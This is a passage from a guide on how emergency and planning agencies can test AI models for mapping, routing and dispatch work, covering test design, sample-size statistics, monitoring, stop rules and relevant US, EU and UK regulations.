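An agency should test a model on its own records, together with the mapping tools and the staff who will check the answers. If none of 300 independent test cases fails, the agency can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases, also without a failure. US federal agencies must already test AI that they use for safety-critical emergency work, and EU rules for emergency dispatch apply from December 2027. Neither set of rules specifies a number of cases or a maximum distance error, so most of the procedure below is a recommendation based on the failures described in earlier sections.

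### Define the task and the forbidden uses

A task described as "help dispatchers with maps" is too vague to test. An ambulance service could instead write: "Given an address that the caller has confirmed, propose a route for a dispatcher to approve within 20 seconds, using the county's live list of closed roads." This description specifies what the model receives, what it produces, who checks the answer and how long that person has.

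The service should also list what nobody may use the model for, such as:

- guessing an address that the caller hasn't confirmed
- drawing or shrinking an evacuation area
- proposing a route when the list of closed roads is more than ten minutes old
- giving directions straight to the public

Software should enforce these limits where possible, because staff in a hurry will use whatever is on the screen. For instance, it can disable the route request button when the list of closures is out of date.

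Next, the agency lists the errors it fears, rates how severe each is, and sets a pass mark for each before anyone sees a result. Otherwise the agency will be tempted to accept a 3% error rate because the model achieved it. The error rate of current practice is a sensible starting point for each pass mark, though many agencies will have to measure it for the first time.

### Build the test set from local records

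Public benchmarks can help an agency choose which models to try, but they don't cover its streets, and their questions may be in a model's training data. The agency needs its own test cases, with correct answers from GIS records that staff have checked.

Two people should work out each answer separately, and a third should settle any disagreement. The disagreements also show how closely careful officers' answers match.

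One part of the set should be a random sample of last year's real requests, which shows how often the system fails in ordinary work. The other part should contain cases that staff have chosen because they are difficult:

| Type of case | Example | Error it can reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rural area | A farm with no house number | Placing the farm in the nearest village |
| Old map | A 1960s tree order showing roads that have since moved | Matching the map to the wrong field |
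| Duplicate place name | A caller on Church Road in a county with four of them | Choosing one without asking |
| Recent closure | A bridge that closed this morning | Relying on old road data |
| Shared edge | A parcel that touches the flood zone but isn't in it | Confusing touching with overlapping |
| Unanswerable question | The nearest shelter in a district that has none | Inventing a shelter |

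Each unanswerable question needs a similar one that does have an answer. Without these, a model that refused every request would get full marks.

The agency should keep its test cases away from the model's developer. OMB, the White House budget office, encourages federal agencies to keep vendors from training their systems on the test data. Under its 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, agencies that can't inspect a model's code or data can either send the model questions themselves or give the vendor test data and get the results back. Sending the questions is better, because a vendor that has seen the cases could train on them before the next test. Even then, the contract should forbid the vendor from training on what the agency sends.

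### Compare the whole system with current practice

The same cases should go through four arrangements:

1. Staff working as they do today.
2. A trained operator with an ordinary GIS or routing service.
3. The model with its tools, before anyone reviews the answer.
4. The model with its tools and the staff who will review its answers.

The reviewed system's results matter most because they are what the public will get. Scoring the unreviewed answers as well shows whether the model or the review caused a failure. An ordinary GIS belongs in the comparison because an agency with outdated software may get most of the benefit from a better GIS, without a language model.

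Staff should work at their normal speed and shouldn't see the same case in two arrangements, since they might remember the answer. The simplest way to do this is to assign cases to people at random.

Reviewers are hard to test when the model is good, because they see few wrong answers. If 4% of drafts are wrong and reviewers catch three-quarters of those, 1% of the final answers are wrong. But 300 drafts would contain only about 12 errors from which to estimate the share that reviewers catch. The agency can add to these by planting errors, such as a boundary moved one street east. It should tell staff in advance that some drafts will contain planted errors, and keep those drafts out of live systems. It should also spread them over several weeks, because people who find a mistake in every third draft will check more carefully than usual.

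Reviewers can also change a correct answer to a wrong one, so the agency should count those changes too.

### Measures for each task

| Task | What to measure | Dangerous error to count separately |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Locating an address | Median, 95th-percentile and largest distance error | Wrong street, or wrong side of a river or railway |
| Tracing a boundary | Overlap score, and the number of properties wrongly included and wrongly left out | Homes missing from a flood zone or evacuation area |
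| Finding a route | Share of routes passable from start to finish, and extra minutes compared with the best route | A route through fire, floodwater or a closed road |
| Reporting damage | Share of damaged buildings missed, and share of intact buildings reported as damaged | A missed collapse in an occupied building |
| Explaining a planning rule | Share of answers that include every rule that applies | An invented rule, or a missing hazard restriction |
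| Refusing an unanswerable question | Share correctly refused, and share of answerable questions wrongly refused | A made-up location |

The 95th percentile is the distance that 95% of the errors don't exceed. The largest error depends on the size of the test, since 3,000 cases will usually produce a larger one than 300. An agency that compares two models on their largest errors must therefore use the same cases for both. The share of answers more than 50 metres off doesn't tend to rise with the number of cases.

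For boundaries, a GIS can count the address points that fall inside one polygon but not the other. If a flood zone contains 1,000 homes and a draft includes 970 of them plus 60 outside the zone, the agency should report the 30 homes wrongly left out separately from the 60 wrongly included, because leaving a home out is much more dangerous.

A program can use the road graph to check whether each route is passable, including for the vehicle's height and weight. Someone should also drive a sample of the routes, since the graph may be wrong.

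An agency should measure misses and false alarms separately because a useless model can have high overall accuracy. If a storm destroys 50 of 1,000 buildings, a model that never reports damage is 95% accurate but misses every destroyed building.

### Repeated runs and paired tests

The same request can produce different answers, as i.AI found when it ran each document through Extract three times for *Extract evaluation*. If a model gets a case wrong in one run out of ten, five runs have a 41% chance of revealing the problem and ten have a 65% chance. An agency should therefore run the most dangerous cases at least ten times, and count a case as failed if any run produces a dangerous error. It must still count ten runs of one case as one case in the sample size.

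A paired test changes one detail of a request and keeps everything else the same. For damage reports, the agency can submit the same image with its true place name, the name of a famous disaster site, the name of a place not known for disasters, and no name. The correct answer is the same each time, so any consistent difference in the model's answers comes from the name.

The useful cases in a paired test are those in which the answer changes. An agency might submit 200 images of intact buildings, each with two names, and find that the answer changes for 20 of them. In 17, the model raises a false alarm only with the disaster-linked name, and in the other three, only with the uneventful one. If the name had no effect, a split at least this uneven would be about as likely as getting 17 or more heads, or 17 or more tails, in 20 coin tosses, which happens about once in 390 tries. The agency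 can therefore conclude that the name is influencing the model.

The same method works for zoning. An officer can ask the model about the same plot twice, changing only the neighbourhood's name, to see whether the answer depends on the model's training data about that area.

### Automatic checks

The silent coordinate errors described earlier, such as swapped numbers and confused units, are cheap to check for. Software should check every answer, in the test and afterwards:

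- Coordinate order: every point should fall inside the agency's area. If a point falls outside but would be inside with its two numbers reversed, the script has probably swapped latitude and longitude.
- Units: the system should return the right length for lines that the agency has already measured, such as a 1,000-metre stretch of road running north–south and another running east–west.
- Reference system: each map layer should carry the expected label, and a few surveyed landmarks should appear where they really are.
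- Polygon validity: a boundary should end where it starts, never cross itself and enclose a plausible area. The usual area formula can give zero for a boundary shaped like a figure of eight, because it subtracts one loop from the other.
- Completeness: the process should stop if a search returns an empty list or an alert has no area attached.

These checks can miss swapped coordinates. Around Erzincan, a city in eastern Turkey, latitude and longitude are both between 39 and 40 degrees, so swapping them moves a point only about 36 km, and it may stay inside the province. More importantly, the checks catch malformed answers but not valid polygons in the wrong field. The agency should test the checks by feeding in swapped coordinates and broken shapes.

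### How many cases to test

If a system fails on a share $p$ of requests, and the test cases are independent, the chance that $n$ cases in a row all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. The agency wants this chance to be at most 5% for any failure rate it would consider too high. For a limit of 1%, that means

$$0.99^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

If a model handles 299 test cases without a failure, an agency can be 95% confident that the model's failure rate is below 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% with the same confidence takes 2,995 cases without a failure. Dividing 3 by the failure-rate limit gives the approximate number of cases needed.

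If some cases fail, the agency needs a larger test to support the same conclusion:

| Failures in the test | Cases needed to show a rate below 1% | Cases needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 628 | about 6,290 |
| 3 | 773 | about 7,750 |

The agency has to choose a row before it starts. If it plans 299 cases but would extend the test to 473 if it saw one failure, a bad system gets a second chance. One with a true failure rate of 1% would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

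The smallest test also often rejects good systems. A system that fails on 0.5% of requests meets the 1% limit, but it has only a 22% chance of passing 299 cases without a failure. If the agency plans 773 cases and accepts up to three failures, that system's chance of passing rises to about 46%. An agency that can run more cases should plan a larger test that allows a few failures, except for errors it can't accept at all.

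Several questions about one map are not independent tests, because a model that misreads the legend may get all of them wrong. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of questions by $1 + (m-1)r$, where $m$ is the number of questions per map and $r$ is the correlation between results on the same map, from 0 to 1. With ten questions on each of 30 maps and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 3.7, so the 300 questions count as about 81 independent ones. A perfect score then shows only that the failure rate is below about 3.6%.

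Each group that matters also needs enough cases of its own. If only 30 of the 300 cases are rural and none fails, the rural failure rate could still be as high as 9.5%. Similarly, showing that a model misses less than 1% of damaged buildings takes about 300 damaged buildings, not counting intact ones.

### Why rare dangerous cases need deliberate sampling

A random sample can miss the most dangerous requests. Suppose one ambulance request in 1,000 involves a road that closed in the past hour, and the system sends the crew down the closed road in half of these cases. A random sample of 300 requests has a 74% chance of including no such closure.

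Road closures add only 0.05 percentage points to the overall failure rate, so the system could meet a limit of 0.1%. But a service with 130,000 calls a year, such as Copenhagen's, would send about 65 crews towards closed roads each year.

The agency should collect a separate set of test cases with road closures. It can use past closures and create more by closing roads at random in a copy of the road data. If the system fails half the time, a few dozen cases will make this obvious.

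Results from the deliberately chosen cases need weighting before the agency combines them with the rest. If half of the closure cases fail and 0.2% of ordinary cases fail, the overall rate is

$$0.001 \times 0.5 + 0.999 \times 0.002 \approx 0.0025$$

or 0.25%. Closures cause a fifth of these failures despite being one request in 1,000. Pooling 300 closure cases and 300 ordinary ones without weights would give a failure rate of about 25%, which is true of neither group.

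An agency can't measure the rarest risks by testing. To show that a system leaves people out of an evacuation area in fewer than one in a million cases, the agency would need to test about three million independent cases. For errors that could kill many people, it needs a safeguard that works even if the model is wrong, such as a second officer who draws the area without seeing the model's version.

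### Run the system beside existing practice

A system that passes should next receive live requests, with its answers hidden from dispatchers so that they don't influence any decision. Afterwards, the agency compares the system's location and the dispatcher's with the place where the crew found the patient. It should also check some cases in which the dispatcher and the system agreed, since both may have been wrong.

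A service with 40 suitable requests a day would need 75 days to reach 3,000. That period may not include a flood or a wildfire, so the agency should add exercises based on invented disasters, such as a flood on the local river. The exercises shouldn't replay famous disasters, because the model may have been trained on accounts of them and do better, or raise more alarms, than it would in a new one.

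An agency can't learn how staff will react to the system's advice while the answers are hidden from them. In the next stage, staff see the answers for a random half of the requests, with the usual safeguards in place. If that goes well, the agency can extend the system to more staff or areas. The UK government plans to expand trials of its planning assessment tool to up to ten more councils in late 2026 if the results are good, according to *AI tool to slash planning decision times*. An agency that makes expansion depend on good results should publish in advance what would count as good.

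### Decide in advance when to stop

One error of the worst kind, such as a route into a fire, should stop the trial immediately, even if a dispatcher caught it. A monthly limit on less serious errors avoids arguments about whether each one was bad luck.

For example, a service with 1,000 requests a month might accept a wrong-street rate of 0.1%, or about one a month, and stop using the system if it finds four in a month. If the true rate is 0.1%, chance alone will trigger the rule in about 2% of months, or about once every four years. If the rate rises to 0.5%, the rule has a 73% chance of stopping the system within the first month. Someone on every shift needs the authority to switch the system off.

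### Plan for network failures

Fires, floods and storms can cut the connection to a model or routing service when the agency needs it. Staff should have a recent copy of the road data and a GIS that both work offline, with paper maps as a last resort.

The agency should test how the system handles outages by disconnecting each service in turn while staff are working. It needs to know whether the system reports that the routing service is unavailable or answers from the model's memory, which would be much more dangerous. It should also time dispatchers as they carry on by hand, and repeat the exercise regularly, because people who rarely find a route themselves will get slower at it.

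### Retest after each change

A test result applies only to the combination of model, settings, instructions, tools and map data tested. A newer model can do much worse than its predecessor, as GPT-5.1 did on QSTRBench, so an agency can't count results from an old version towards the 300 or 3,000 cases for a new one.

When the model changes, the agency should repeat the full test and add some new cases so that nobody can tune the system to the old ones. After a routine map update, a smaller test near the places that changed may be enough. The agency should also update the correct answers. Otherwise, if a council has rezoned a street, a model that gives the new rule will be marked wrong.

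A vendor may also update a model without telling its customers, so the contract should fix the version and require notice of any change. Running 20 familiar cases every morning takes little effort and can reveal some unannounced changes.

### What the law requires

Whether an agency must do any of this depends on where it is and what it uses the model for. These were the main AI-specific rules in December 2026:

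| Rules | Who must follow them | Legal duty | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies with high-impact AI | Test before use, assess the impact, monitor and train staff | 3 April 2026 |
| EU AI Act, emergency calls and dispatch | Organisations that supply or use such systems | Test, monitor and provide human oversight | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2030 for many systems already in use |
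| UK transparency standard | Central government departments and some other national bodies | Publish a record of the tool | Already in force |

The sample sizes, distance limits, planted errors and paired tests above are recommendations everywhere.

### US federal agencies

Under OMB memo M-25-21, AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it is used for safety-critical functions of emergency services or for traffic control. A system can be high-impact even if a person makes the final decision.

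Before using such a system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes and compare its expected benefits with the existing process. An agency reviewer who had no part in developing the system must examine the assessment. The agency must then watch for changes in the system, its data or its use, and reassess it after any significant modification. It must also provide a fail-safe where practicable. If a system didn't meet these requirements by the April 2026 deadline, the agency had to stop using it.

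But the rules have large gaps. They don't bind a county 911 centre or a city zoning office. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer approves them, and that official can also waive individual requirements. The memorandum's definition of an AI system also excludes common commercial products with AI inside them and lists map navigation as an example, so the rules could leave out some route-finding tools altogether.

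An agency can also decide that a system presumed to be high-impact isn't. In January 2026, the Department of Homeland Security listed 51 active uses as high-impact and another 46 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). One of the 46 was an immigration enforcement tool that helps officers extract information from records. The department said its outputs were "limited to normalized address data" and were not a principal basis for decisions. By the same reasoning, an agency could exempt a tool that supplies addresses to ambulance dispatchers, even though a wrong address can be fatal.

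Agencies have complied unevenly. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Department of Labor said it had met the requirements, while NASA's public inventory still listed the independent review of its only high-impact use as incomplete. Homeland Security filled in most of its missing entries in July, months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) also describes a Coast Guard tool for detecting people in distress in the water. The department had listed the tool as a pilot, although it had been operational since September 2024. The department has since retired it.

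These testing duties may be fairly durable. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces the Biden and Trump administrations' requirements to the same decade of work by campaigners, companies and researchers.

### Emergency dispatch in the EU

The EU's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if it is intended to evaluate emergency calls, dispatch emergency services or set dispatch priorities. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the duties for these systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Replacing the underlying model might count as a significant change, so an agency that does this may have to comply before 2030.

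Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, usually the developer, to test a high-risk system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. An agency can become the provider if it uses a general-purpose chatbot for a high-risk job such as dispatching ambulances.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI systems* (2026) classify a system that sorts emergency calls by urgency and directs responders as high-risk. A system that predicts a wildfire's path and clearly recommends where to send crews is also high-risk, even if staff make the decision. A system that only forecasts floods or fires isn't covered. One that helps commanders position equipment before a likely emergency is exempt if people evaluate and confirm the priorities.

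Two of the other examples show that these categories don't always reflect how dangerous a location error could be. The European Commission doesn't classify software that transcribes emergency calls and picks out keywords as high-risk, because it doesn't evaluate the call. But if the software writes "Mill Lane" as "Hill Lane", an ambulance may go to the wrong street. The Commission also exempts a display that shows commanders where casualties are, because it only presents existing facts. An agency should still test whether both systems give the correct locations.

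The examples could still change. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), which covers the general principles, states that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. The Act doesn't list planning permission as a high-risk use, so a zoning assistant will usually fall outside these duties.

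### Transparency records in the UK

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) requires agencies to disclose certain algorithmic tools but not to test them. According to the UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), central government departments and national bodies that provide public services must publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly. The record explains the technology, the data and how the agency manages the risks. Agencies publish it once the tool is in a public pilot or in use.

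The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023) encourages but does not require such records from the wider public sector, including councils. This covers most of the planning officers who use tools such as Extract, as well as local fire services.

According to Digital Land's *A note on the technology*, Extract's developers concluded that their tool was exempt because it doesn't assist a decision with public effect, though they were preparing a record anyway. The exemption is debatable. Under the UK guidance, software that converts images to text is probably out of scope when it digitises an archive but may be in scope when it reads application forms. Extract digitises old documents, but a council may later use the resulting boundary to decide whether a homeowner needs permission. Most teams take three to five hours to write a record once they have the information,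 so a council could publish one voluntarily and include its own test results.
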